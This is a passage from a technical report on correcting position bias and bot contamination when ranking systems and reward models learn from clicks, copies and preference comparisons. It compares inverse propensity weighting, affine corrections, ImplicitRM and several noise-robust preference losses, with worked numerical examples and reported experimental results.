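Weighting clicks by accurate propensities closed most of the gap between training on plain clicks and training on expert labels. Weighting by propensities estimated from the log did worse than no correction on the Yahoo data but helped on the Microsoft data. The shortfall arose partly because simulated users saw only ten results. When Niu and colleagues let these users click anywhere in the list, weighting by estimated propensities scored 0.678 on the Yahoo data, against 0.663 for the best version trained on plain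 clicks.

These results came from a weak existing ranker, trained on 1% of the labels. When Niu and colleagues used one trained on 20%, the correction methods often did no better than training on uncorrected clicks. A good ranker leaves few relevant items near the bottom of the list, so a click there is more likely to be a mistake, and weighting makes these clicks count the most. The corrections also lost their advantage as the existing ranker ordered results more randomly, but this is less worrying because clicks on randomly ordered results have little position bias to correct.

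### How much human error weighting tolerates

People sometimes click on results they don't want. Suppose someone who looks at an item clicks it with probability c₁ if it is relevant to them and c₀ if it isn't. The click rate at rank k is then

θ_k × [c₁r + c₀(1 − r)]

and dividing by θ_k leaves c₀ + (c₁ − c₀)r. Every item's score contains the same constant c₀, so the order of the items is still right as long as people click relevant items more often than irrelevant ones.

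Joachims and colleagues checked this in simulation by raising the share of viewed irrelevant results that users clicked by mistake from 0 to 30%. At the highest rate, 59.8% of clicks were on irrelevant results. The weighted ranker's advantage over the unweighted one grew with the noise, and the weighted ranker kept improving with more data.

An older simulation also found that learning gets gradually worse as noise increases. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) trained a search engine on comparisons between results that simulated users clicked and results they skipped. They varied how badly the users misjudged the result summaries, so that 5%, 11%, 18% or 48% of the comparisons were wrong. The engine improved on its starting point in every case, though by less as the errors increased.

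These results are encouraging for logs with many careless people. They don't show how many bots a ranker can tolerate, because every mistaken click came from a simulated user who had looked at the result. The mistaken clicks in the formula above therefore contain the factor θ_k, so dividing by θ_k reduces them to a constant.

### Why weighting magnifies bots

A crawler can follow a link at rank 10 as easily as one at rank 1. Suppose bots make a fraction ε of sessions and click every result with probability b, whatever its rank. The logged click rate is

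(1 − ε)θ_k r + εb

and the weighted score is

(1 − ε)r + εb / θ_k

Weighting restores the human part to its proper size, but it also divides the bots' clicks by a propensity that never applied to them.

For example, suppose bots make 2% of sessions and click each result with probability 0.3. Everyone looks at the item at rank 1, which has relevance 0.1, and 5% of people look at the item at rank 10, which nobody wants.

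| | Relevance 0.1, rank 1 | Relevance 0, rank 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human clicks per session | 0.98 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.098 | 0 |
| Bot clicks per session | 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 | 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 |
| Logged click rate | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Weighted score | 0.104 / 1 = 0.104 | 0.006 / 0.05 = 0.12 |

The plain click rates rank these two items correctly, but weighting reverses their order. In this example, this happens once bots exceed about 1.7% of sessions.

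The bots' share of clicks is also small, at about 6% if the page lists ten results and people click once per session on average. The weighted ranker in Joachims and colleagues' simulation coped with ten times that share of mistaken clicks because those clicks came from people.

Bots that imitate human attention would damage the weighted scores less than crude crawlers do. If they looked at rank 10 as rarely as people do, their clicks would also contain the factor θ_k, and weighting would add 0.006 to every item's score without changing the order. Crude crawlers are much easier to filter out, however.

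A common safeguard is clipping, which sets a minimum value for the propensities. A minimum of 0.1 lowers the unwanted item's score from 0.12 to 0.06, which restores the correct order. But clipping also halves the score that good items at rank 10 get from human clicks. Even without bots, an item at rank 10 with relevance 0.18 would score 0.09 and fall below the item at the top, which has relevance 0.1.

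Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating propensities somewhat does a ranker little harm, but underestimating them can make it much worse. This is a good reason to clip propensities when bots are present, though clipping only limits the weight of a bot's click and doesn't remove it.

### The affine correction

Search researchers have already solved a similar problem with human clicks. Joachims and others observed that people click on top results partly because they trust the search engine, even when the summary looks wrong. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) proved in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* that no choice of weights can undo this trust bias except in rare special cases, and their argument also applies to bots.

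The right weight for a click depends on the item's relevance, which the developer is trying to find out. Suppose two equally relevant items are at ranks 1 and 10. The weights should give them equal scores. In the bot example, if nobody wants either item, both have a click rate of 0.006, so a click at rank 10 should count the same as one at rank 1. If both have relevance 0.1, the click rates are 0.104 and 0.0109, so a click at rank 10 should count 9.5 times as much. If everybody wants both, it should count about 18 times as much.

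Vardasbi and colleagues' solution is to subtract before dividing. They write the click rate as

click rate = α_k r + β_k

where β_k is the click rate that an irrelevant item would get at rank k, and α_k is how much the rate rises as relevance goes from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call a relationship of this form affine. The corrected score is the average, over sessions, of

(click − β_k) / α_k

where a click is 1 and no click is 0. Its expected value is (α_k r + β_k − β_k) / α_k, which is r.

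In the bot example, β is 0.006 at every rank, and α_k is 0.98 × θ_k, which gives 0.98 at rank 1 and 0.049 at rank 10. The corrected scores are

rank 1: (0.104 − 0.006) / 0.98 = 0.1

rank 10: (0.006 − 0.006) / 0.049 = 0

These are the true relevances. At rank 10, each click adds about 20 to the item's total and each session without a click subtracts about 0.12, so the total for an item that only bots click averages zero.

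This correction works only if bots' clicks don't depend on the item. They can depend on the rank, since each rank has its own β_k. But if bots favour the unwanted item and click it with probability 0.6, its click rate is 0.012 and its corrected score is 0.12, which puts it back above the better item. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, showed that methods that reweight or adjust individual clicks can be unbiased only when the click rate is an affine function of relevance, so another formula of the same type won't correct for bots that favour particular items.

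The bots' share of sessions also has to be the same for every query, unless the developer estimates β separately for each one. If bots make 2% of all sessions but 10% of those that search for headphones, an unwanted pair at rank 10 has a click rate of 0.03. Subtracting the usual 0.006 and dividing by 0.049 gives it a score of 0.49.

Small errors in β matter most at low ranks. Oosterhuis gives the expected error of the corrected score as

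[(α_k − α̂_k)r + β_k − β̂_k] / α̂_k

where the hats mark estimates. If the developer estimates β as 0.005 instead of 0.006, the score is too high by 0.001 at rank 1 and by 0.02 at rank 10. Even a rough correction can be worthwhile, though. A developer who thinks bots make 1% of sessions when they really make 2% will calculate scores of 0.102 and 0.061 for the two items, which is at least the right order.

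The correction also needs a lot of data. In this example, estimating an item's relevance with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 240 sessions if the item is at rank 1 and about 6,200 if it is at rank 10.

In Vardasbi and colleagues' simulations, the affine correction beat weighting alone with more than a million training clicks, but was sometimes slightly worse with fewer. When position bias was mild and the true values of α and β were known, it performed almost as well as a ranker trained on the true labels. Under severe position bias, it was still improving at eight million clicks. The simulated users had trust bias, but none were bots.

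Vardasbi and colleagues also estimated α and β from the clicks themselves, by alternating between guessing which items were relevant and updating the click rates to fit. Performance was nearly as good, even though the estimates of α were often too low. They suggest that getting β right matters more, which makes sense because multiplying every α by the same factor rescales all the scores without changing their order.

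A swap experiment can help find β and can also reveal bots. If 40% of people like an item, its click rate in the example is 0.398 at rank 1 and 0.0256 at rank 10, a ratio of 0.064. If 10% of people like it, the ratio is 0.105. Under the position-based click model, both ratios should be 0.05. If less popular items seem to lose a smaller share of their clicks when moved down the page, some clicks probably don't depend on whether a person looked at the item.

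Plotting each item's click rate at rank 10 against its rate at rank 1 gives a straight line. Its slope is 0.05, the true ratio of the propensities, and its intercept is 0.0057. If the bots' click rate, β, is the same at both ranks, the intercept equals β × (1 − 0.05), so β is 0.006. If it changes with rank, the line can't determine the rate at each rank, and the developer needs items known to be irrelevant. Their click rate at rank k gives β_k directly, but showing them on purpose makes the product slightly worse.

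### Reward models and the meaning of silence

A chatbot that shows one answer at a time has no ranking to correct for, but some kinds of answer get few reactions however much people like them. ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues propose for training reward models on behaviour such as copying, estimates users' tendency to react alongside their preferences. It starts from the equation given earlier, in which a copy appears only if the user likes the response and is inclined to act. These two conditions divide the records into four groups.

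| | User inclined to act | User not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the response | copy | no copy |
| Dislikes the response | no copy | no copy |

The developer can recognise only the top-left group. For the other three, ImplicitRM uses two small neural networks that share a frozen language model. One estimates y, the probability that a user likes the response, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user is inclined to act. If these are independent for a given prompt and response, the chance of no copy is 1 − yt, and Bayes' rule gives

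P(liked | no copy) = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

P(inclined to act | no copy) = t(1 − y) / (1 − yt)

Suppose the current estimate is that 60% of users like a certain response. If it answers a factual question, where users copy 80% of the answers they like, the probability that a user liked it falls to 23% when they don't copy it. If it belongs to a casual chat, where users copy only 10% of what they like, the probability falls only to 57%.

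Training alternates between two steps. First, ImplicitRM uses the current y and t to calculate these probabilities for every record in a batch, counting a copy as certainly liked and certainly acted on. Then it holds the probabilities fixed and adjusts both networks to fit them, using an ordinary classifier's cross-entropy loss but with fractional labels. The updated networks are used to calculate the probabilities for the next batch.

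Wang and colleagues prove that if the group probabilities are correct, the preference loss is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the loss the developer would get if they knew whether every user liked every response. This is because the fractional labels average to the true preference. In the factual example, 48% of users copy and get a label of 1, and the other 52% get a label of 0.23, so the average label is 0.6.

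This condition is hard to meet because correct group probabilities require correct values of y and t, and the log records only their product, the rate at which people copy. If 48% of users copy a response, perhaps 60% like it and 80% of those copy it, or perhaps 80% like it and 60% of those copy it. Click models have the same ambiguity between position and relevance. The networks can resolve it only by relying on assumptions about how preference and action vary from one response to another.

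### How ImplicitRM performed on simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets of explicit ratings. They split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked, then hid some of the likes to imitate users who stay silent. The test sets kept all their labels. The table gives R², which is 1 when the model's predictions match the labels perfectly and 0 when they are no better than always predicting the average.

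| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM did much better than treating silence as dislike, but only 0.03 to 0.05 better than the strongest alternative on each dataset. Those alternatives also allow for the possibility that a silent user liked the response. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for some feedback being more likely to be given than other feedback, but it did poorly because Wang and colleagues had to adapt it by counting silence as dislike.

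The default base model was already a trained reward model, which might have made the task easier. But ImplicitRM also helped with ordinary language models. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, for example, it raised R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.479 to 0.755.

The way the simulation hid likes is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues argue for estimating t mainly because people copy good factual answers more readily than good conversation. But as they describe the simulation, it hid likes at random until a chosen share remained visible, so a liked answer was equally likely to be copied whatever its subject. Fixing the action network instead of training it lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.787 to 0.646, which they take as evidence that users' inclination to act varies. R² may instead have dropped because the fixed network had the wrong average value.

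They also varied the share of likes that stayed visible from 10% to 90%. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over treating silence as dislike was about 0.65 when 10% of likes were visible and 0.10 when 90% were. Hearts on Meta's chatbot are far rarer than visible likes in any of these settings. If users like half of its messages, they give a heart to only about 0.2% of those.

The team then trained two chat models using reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, and had another language model judge whether the chat models' responses to harmful requests were safe. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using ImplicitRM instead of the reward model that treats missing feedback as dislike raised the safety score from 0.838 to 0.926 on the HarmBench test and from 0.765 to 0.883 on WildGuardMix. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the same change raised the HarmBench score from 0.908 to 0.982.

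These gains show that ImplicitRM recovered the hidden labels well enough to be useful in training, but not that learning from copies makes a chatbot safer. The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are ratings of how harmful each response is, whereas real users may copy a harmful answer because it does what they asked.

### What an automated copy does to ImplicitRM

ImplicitRM assigns every copy to the group that liked the response and acted, with probability 1, even if software made the copy.

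The damage is greatest for responses that people rarely copy. If the action network has the right value of t, training settles where the estimated preference equals

logged copy rate / t

which has the same form as inverse propensity weighting. Suppose bots receive 1% of responses and copy half of them, adding 0.005 to every response's copy rate. A user asks for help with some code, and the chatbot can either write the code or ask a clarifying question. People copy half of the code they like but only 1% of the questions they like.

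| Response | People who like it | Logged copy rate | t | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40% | 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.203 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Clarifying question | 0% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The reward model scores a question that nobody likes higher than the other response to the same prompt, so a chat model trained on these scores would learn to ask the question.

In practice, the action network learns from the same log, so the bots' copies may make it overestimate how readily people copy questions. That would raise t and lower the question's score. The log fits a higher score and a higher t equally well, so it doesn't determine which one training will produce.

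Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a copy means approval. They leave noisy positives, such as accidental clicks, to later work, and suggest estimating uncertainty or using loss functions that are less sensitive to errors. Wang, Pan and colleagues consider both wrong labels and selective feedback in *CausalRM*, a related method.

### Adding the missing false positives

The obvious repair is to add a fifth group, for records that bots produced. If bots receive a fraction ε of responses and copy them with probability b, the copy rate becomes

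(1 − ε)yt + εb

and the probability that a given copy came from a person is

λ = (1 − ε)yt / [(1 − ε)yt + εb]

A person's copy shows that the person liked the response. A bot's copy provides no information about people, so the best guess after seeing one is still y. The label for a copy should therefore be

λ + (1 − λ)y

instead of 1. In the example, suppose that 40% of people like both the code and the clarifying question. A copy of the code has a 98% chance of coming from a person, and its label is 0.99. A copy of the question has only a 44% chance, and its label is 0.67.

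The developer has to treat bots' silence the same way, since it doesn't show that anybody disliked the response. With both changes, the labels again average out to y, so the loss is still unbiased. The condition is now even stronger, because the developer has to know the bots' copy rate, εb, as well as y and t. Without further information, adding the term to the model would only let it fit the same log in another way.

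A bot detector with known error rates is one source of information. Correcting its results on the copies alone for those error rates gives the share of copies that bots made, 1 − λ. The developer has to do this separately for each kind of response, because a figure for the whole log would hide the difference between code and clarifying questions.

The developer could also run an experiment that changes how easily people can copy a response without changing how much they like it. For a random group of users, the developer could move the copy button into a menu, much like moving a search result down the page. Human copies should fall by the same proportion for every response of a given kind, while bots' copies stay the same. Plotting the copy rates with the button visible against those with it hidden then gives a line like the one from the swap experiment, and the developer can work out εb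 from its height. This assumes that the menu doesn't affect the bots, which is reasonable for a script that triggers the button directly. But an AI agent that works from screenshots may miss a hidden button, as a person would.

An easier check is to count reactions to responses that nobody could have liked, such as blank messages caused by a server fault. Any hearts on these came from bots or from accidental taps, and both belong in the false-positive rate. Error messages work less well for measuring copies, because people often copy them to search for the cause.

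All of these methods measure how often bots react to one set of responses and then apply that rate to others. If the bots copy every answer that contains a table, the developer can't learn this from their reactions to blank messages. The developer would need a separate value of b for answers with tables, and could get one by running test agents or by asking verified people which answers they prefer.

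## Estimating preferences when the bad records are unknown

The corrections for bots described so far require a number that the log doesn't contain, such as how often bots react or the probability that a given record came from one. Methods from robust statistics assume only that a limited share of the records is bad, and the theory behind them deals with how far wrong an estimate can be when nobody knows which ones. These methods can limit the error caused by bots that favor the same things, but they can't eliminate it.

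### Contamination models and the breakdown point

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed the model now called Huber contamination. It has the same form as the earlier mixture, (1 − ε) P_human + ε P_bot, and places no restriction on P_bot. But *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) points out that the adversary in this model can only add records and can't see the good ones.

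The strong contamination model removes both limits. As *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) defines it, an algorithm requests n good records, but before it receives them, an adversary inspects them all and replaces any εn of them with records of their choice.

Suppose people are evenly split between responses A and B, and 5% of comparisons are corrupted (ε = 0.05). Under Huber's model, bots that always choose A raise its share of wins to 52.5%. Under the strong model, the adversary can change B's wins into wins for A, which raises A's share to 55%. Huber's model suits most bots, since they can't delete the records of what people did. The strong model comes closer to describing an operator who takes over real accounts.

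More data doesn't solve the problem, because a slight human preference for A would produce the same 52.5% without any bots. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) states more generally that when ε stays constant, no estimator's error is certain to shrink to zero as the data grows.

A developer therefore has to assume an upper limit on ε. Under Huber's model, if the limit is 5%, a win rate above 52.5% for A shows that people prefer A. If the limit is 10%, the win rate has to exceed 55%. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) reports that Luo and Gao (2026) worked out the unavoidable loss of precision from not knowing ε when constructing a confidence interval for a single quantity.

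The breakdown point of an estimator is the largest fraction of contaminated records for which its error stays bounded. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because one sufficiently extreme record can move it any distance. The median has a breakdown point of one half, the maximum for the type of estimator studied in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024).

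A few bot sessions can distort the mean dwell time much more than the median. Suppose people spend 40 seconds on a page on average, and bots leave 2% of sessions open for an hour. The mean becomes 0.98 × 40 + 0.02 × 3,600, or about 111 seconds. If human dwell times follow an exponential distribution, with many short visits and a few long ones, the median rises only from 27.7 to 28.6 seconds.

| Sessions left open for an hour | Mean (seconds) | Median (seconds) |
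|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 28 |
| 2% | 111 | 29 |
| 20% | 752 | 39 |
| 40% | 1,464 | 72 |
| 51% | 1,856 | 3,600 |

An error can put pages in the wrong order long before it becomes unlimited. If 20% of one page's sessions are idle, its median of 39 seconds ranks it above an uncontaminated page with a median of 35 seconds.

The median is also useless for most of the signals in this report. Hardly any messages receive a heart, so the median number of hearts per message is zero for every version of a chatbot. Bad records can't move the mean of zeros and ones by more than ε, but if ε is 1%, the error can reach one percentage point, which is ten times the share of Meta's messages that receive a heart. Trimming extreme values doesn't help either, because the log records a bot's heart and a person's heart as the same 1.

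### Counting and capping by account

A single label from a bot can look just like one from a person, but their accounts behave differently. Suppose 980 people make five comparisons each and 20 bots make 245 each. Bots are 2% of accounts but make half of the comparisons. If people choose A 60% of the time and bots always choose B, A wins 30% of the logged comparisons. If the developer keeps only five comparisons from each account, bots make 2% of the remaining comparisons and A wins 58.8%.

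It therefore makes sense to measure contamination by account as well as by record. An estimator that tolerates any contamination below 50% is at its limit when it treats these comparisons as separate records, but well within it when it treats each account as one observation. The theory for contamination by account is less developed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* discusses contamination of whole nodes in a network, which are equivalent to accounts here, and includes ranking from pairwise comparisons among the problems to study under similar contamination.

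Grouping records by account also makes some bots easier to find. The developer can describe each account by its habits, such as how often it chooses the longer answer or the one with a table. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) notes that the principles behind robust estimators for one quantity tend to produce estimators that are hard to compute when there are many quantities. A filter is a practical alternative. It looks for the combination of habits in which accounts vary most and, if the variation is suspiciously large, removes the accounts responsible.

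Suppose human accounts have a standard deviation of 1 along some combination of habits, and 2% of all accounts are bots that sit a distance D from the human average. The bots shift the overall average by 0.02D and add about 0.02D² to the variance. At D = 10, they shift the average by 0.2 but triple the variance, so the filter finds them. At D = 2, they add only 8% to the variance, so the filter may miss them, but they shift the average by only 0.04, which can still reverse a close preference. A group of people with unusual habits can also add variance, so the filter may remove those people too.

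A cap works only if accounts are hard to get. In the earlier example, the operator could spread the same 4,900 comparisons over 980 new accounts, five on each. Bots would then be half the accounts and make half the comparisons, and the cap would remove nothing. At a dollar per account, the cap raises the operator's cost from $20 to $980. If registration is free and a script can do it, the cost hardly changes.

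Delegated agents can get around a cap on each account's influence without anyone intending it, because agents that share one model's preferences can each act through a different customer's legitimate account. Capping also changes what the developer is estimating, because someone who uses a product all day then counts no more than someone who tried it for five minutes.

### A loss that corrects for random flips

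Some methods work on the preference records themselves. The simplest assumes that errors are random. Bots that pick either option with equal probability produce such errors, with the same effect as flipping a fraction f = ε/2 of human labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that cancels the effect of such flips on average. They built it for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and showed that it also works for reward models.

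Let L(w, l) be the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for a record in which response w beat response l, and L(l, w) the loss if the result had been the other way round. The flip-corrected loss is

[(1 − f) · L(w, l) − f · L(l, w)] / (1 − 2f)

At f = 0.1 the weights are 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and −0.1/0.8 = −0.125. If w is the response the person really preferred, the log is right nine times in ten, and the average weight on L(w, l) is

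0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1

The average weight on L(l, w) is 0.9 × (−0.125) + 0.1 × 1.125 = 0. So, on average, the developer trains on the loss that clean labels would have given.

If a response wins a share p′ of logged comparisons, the loss leads the model to estimate the human preference as

(p′ − f) / (1 − 2f)

In the earlier example, coin-tossing bots lowered a win rate of 80% to 74%. With f = 0.1, the formula gives 0.64/0.8, which is the original 80%.

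An older method, the conservative loss, adds the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it: (1 − f) · L(w, l) + f · L(l, w). This makes the model less confident in every label and moves its estimate from the logged 74% to 69%, further from the true value.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared these losses by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training comparisons and scored the reviews with a separate sentiment model, where the best possible score was roughly 1.

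| Training loss | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, 40% flipped | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Conservative, 40% flipped | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flip-corrected, 40% flipped | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The test suited the corrected loss because the team had flipped the labels themselves and so knew the rate. They had also kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. On Anthropic's chatbot comparisons, where nobody knows the true rate, they assumed 10%. With the corrected loss, a Llama 2 model's win rate improved by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for the conservative loss.

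The correction needs more data as the flip rate f rises, by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2f)². It needs about 1.6 times as much data at a flip rate of 10%, and 25 times as much at 40%.

It can also make a model overconfident. For a single record, the corrected loss equals

L(w, l) − f/(1 − 2f) × [r(w) − r(l)]

so at f = 0.1 there is a constant reward of 0.125 for every extra point of margin. If each pair appears in the log only once, a large model can keep lowering its training loss by inflating the margins. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof rules this out by limiting the size of the model's parameters. In practice, a developer would have to stop training early or penalise large scores.

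The larger problem is that the developer must know f. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means testing several values on held-out data, but held-out data from a production log contains the same bots. The developer could also include some pairs in which one answer is blank. If the blank answer wins 10% of the time, f is about 10%. This would detect bots that choose at random but not AI agents, which would also reject the blank answer.

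The flips must also be equally likely in either direction. If people choose A 60% of the time and a fifth of comparisons come from bots that always choose B, A wins 48% of the logged comparisons. Correcting with f = 0.1 gives 47.5%, which is further from the true 60%. The formula multiplies every win rate's distance from 50% by 1/(1 − 2f), so it can restore margins that random bots have shrunk but cannot correct a wrong order.

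### Treating bad labels as rare outliers

A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can let the model decide which labels look wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do this with a method called R³M. It gives each comparison i its own adjustment, δᵢ, and sets the probability of the logged result at

σ(r(w) − r(l) + δᵢ)

A large δᵢ explains a surprising label without any change in the rewards. To keep most adjustments at zero, training adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ| to each record's loss. The best δᵢ then has a simple formula:

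δᵢ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − [r(w) − r(l)], 0}

With λ = 0.2, for example, log(1/λ − 1) is 1.39. If the model scores the logged winner 2 points higher, δᵢ is zero and training proceeds as usual. If it scores the logged winner 1 point lower, δᵢ is 2.39. In ordinary training, a record pushes the two scores apart with a force of 1 − σ(r(w) − r(l)), which is 0.73 in the second case. The adjustment reduces this force to 0.2, because it limits every record's force to at most λ.

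Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared error in the learned margins. If s of the n comparisons are outliers, the error is at most

(4/γ²) × (4s/n + C₀ × number of rewards / n)

where γ is at most 1/4 and C₀ is a constant. The second term vanishes as the log grows, but the first vanishes only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. For example, 100 outliers in 10,000 comparisons could grow to 1,000 in a million, but not to 10,000. A product's bots usually grow along with its users. If they supply 2% of comparisons at every size, the first term alone is at least 64 × 0.08 = 5.1. This allows a typical error of about 2.3 points in a margin, more than the 1.39 that separates a response from one it beats 80% of the time.

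The theorem isn't evidence for the adjustments either, because it sets the penalty so high that every δᵢ is zero, which makes the method identical to ordinary training. The case for R³M therefore depends on its experiments.

In one of these, simulated robots learned how to move using comparisons of short clips, and the team flipped the preference labels on the pairs with the largest true difference in reward. A score of 1 in the table means that a robot performed as well as one trained on the true reward.

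| Share of pairs flipped | HalfCheetah, ordinary → R³M | Ant, ordinary → R³M | Hopper, ordinary → R³M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

R³M usually helped, but when 25% of the comparisons were flipped, all three robots failed with or without it. Wu, by contrast, found that flipping the chatbot comparisons with the largest margins did little harm. Clear pairs may matter more when training robots because they mainly have to learn not to fall over.

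The team also trained Llama 2 on two public sets of human comparisons without adding any errors. Claude 3 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred the R³M version to the starting model in 64% of dialogues, compared with 60% for ordinary DPO. On summaries the figures were 62% and 58%. R³M gave a positive adjustment to only 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons, although other researchers have estimated that more than 25% of the labels in that dataset are noisy. R³M seems to pick out only the most surprising labels.

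How surprising a label is depends on what the model has learned from the same log. If AI agents always choose answers with tables, and the model learns to score tables highly, the agents' choices no longer look surprising. The method then applies its adjustments to the choices of people who picked an answer without a table.

### Trimming the log and planning for the worst

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow for a constant fraction of bad records. "Offline" means the system learns from a fixed log. They call their model Huber contamination, but it is the strong form of contamination, because the attacker inspects the data and can then change up to a fraction ε of the records, including the responses themselves.

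Their method starts by fitting a reward model to the 1 − ε share of comparisons that fit it best. It alternates between dropping the worst-fitting records and refitting the model to the rest until the fit stops improving. When the log doesn't cover every kind of response well, the method also keeps every reward function that fits nearly as well. It then looks for the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these functions, measured against a reference.

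Trimming can remove the wrong records. Suppose every comparison is like the earlier one between answers with and without a table, where agents making 5% of the choices raise the table's win rate from 50% to 52.5%. The model learns a slight preference for tables, so the 5% of records that fit it worst are all choices of the answer without a table, and all of them came from people. After trimming, tables win 52.5 of every 95 comparisons, or 55.3%, and the bonus for a table roughly doubles, from 0.10 to 0.21.

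The error is still limited, and this is what Mandal and colleagues prove. If the log covers every kind of response well, the final system's expected reward falls short of the best possible by an amount roughly proportional to

ε × (H³ + √(Hd)) / ξ

H is the number of steps in a task, d is the number of features that describe a response, and ξ measures coverage. ξ is large only if the compared responses differ often enough in every feature and every combination of features. If only 1% of comparisons involve a table, bots that make 1% of comparisons could supply all of those comparisons.

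The proof requires ξ to be at least 5ε, which is a severe condition for a language model. If each answer is described by a vector of d features with length at most 1, ξ can't exceed 4/d, so the proof applies only when bots make at most 0.8/d of the comparisons. That limit is 8% with ten features, but only about one comparison in 5,000 with 4,096 features, the width of the final layer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

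Mandal and colleagues also prove results under weaker coverage conditions, which mainly require the log to cover what a good system would do. Under these conditions, the shortfall is proportional to √ε or, with a different algorithm and condition, to the fourth root of ε. At ε = 1%, the two roots are 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by constants. All the results assume that rewards are a linear function of known features. The team tested the method only in a simulated grid world and left language models to later work.

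*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a system that keeps learning as feedback arrives. The system gives less weight to comparisons involving features it has little data on, where one false label can do the most damage. It sets the weight before the label arrives, so an attacker can't use the label to change the weight. Over K rounds with at most C flipped labels, the total loss has one part from ordinary uncertainty, which grows with √K, and another from the flips, which is proportional to C. If C is a fixed share of K, the average loss per round from uncertainty shrinks towards zero as K grows, but the average loss from flips doesn't.

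Ni and Lai also cover developers who care most about rare bad outcomes. If a developer wants to improve the worst 10% of results rather than the average, the bound on the damage from flips is ten times larger, because an attacker can concentrate on those cases.

### Tests with random and length-dependent flips

Randomly flipped preference labels may need no special method if preferences are clear. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed ordinary training on two well-separated groups of examples with opposite preferences. They proved that the model rarely misorders two responses until the flip rate is close to one half. With N comparisons, the gap between that rate and one half shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N), which is 0.21 for 100 comparisons and 0.03 for 10,000. Less distinct preferences need far more data.

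Flips that follow a pattern are harder to handle than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on Anthropic's chatbot comparisons. They flipped labels at random in some runs, and in others they flipped labels based on answer length so that shorter answers seemed better. The length-based flipping reasonably imitates bots that all tend to pick short answers.

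The paper compares its own method, GAPO, with ordinary DPO and Dr. DPO, an earlier method designed to withstand noisy labels. For each batch of comparisons, GAPO briefly nudges the model in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin. It then gives less weight in training to pairs whose margins fall sharply. The table shows how often each model ranked test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
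|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20%, at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 40%, at random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 10%, by length | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20%, by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40%, by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

With 20% of labels flipped according to length, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO and slightly worse than guessing. It may have given more weight to records that fitted a consistent pattern, which here was the false one. GAPO did better but lost its advantage over DPO at 40%. DPO's odd improvement between 10% and 20% suggests that results vary by a few points from run to run, so the small differences under random flips mean little.

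GAPO is also a weak detector of bad labels. In a separate test with 20% of labels flipped at random, 30% of the pairs in its lowest-weighted fifth were flipped, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth, so most of the lowest-weighted pairs were labeled correctly.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) train on rankings of several answers in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. Their loss gives weight 1 − ρ to the logged ranking and ρ to the worst possible ranking, which is the reverse of the model's current order. With two answers, it equals the conservative loss whenever the model agrees with the label. The listwise loss helped most when errors affected the top of the ranking. In Chowdhury and colleagues' DPO test with random flips, however, the conservative loss did worse than no correction.

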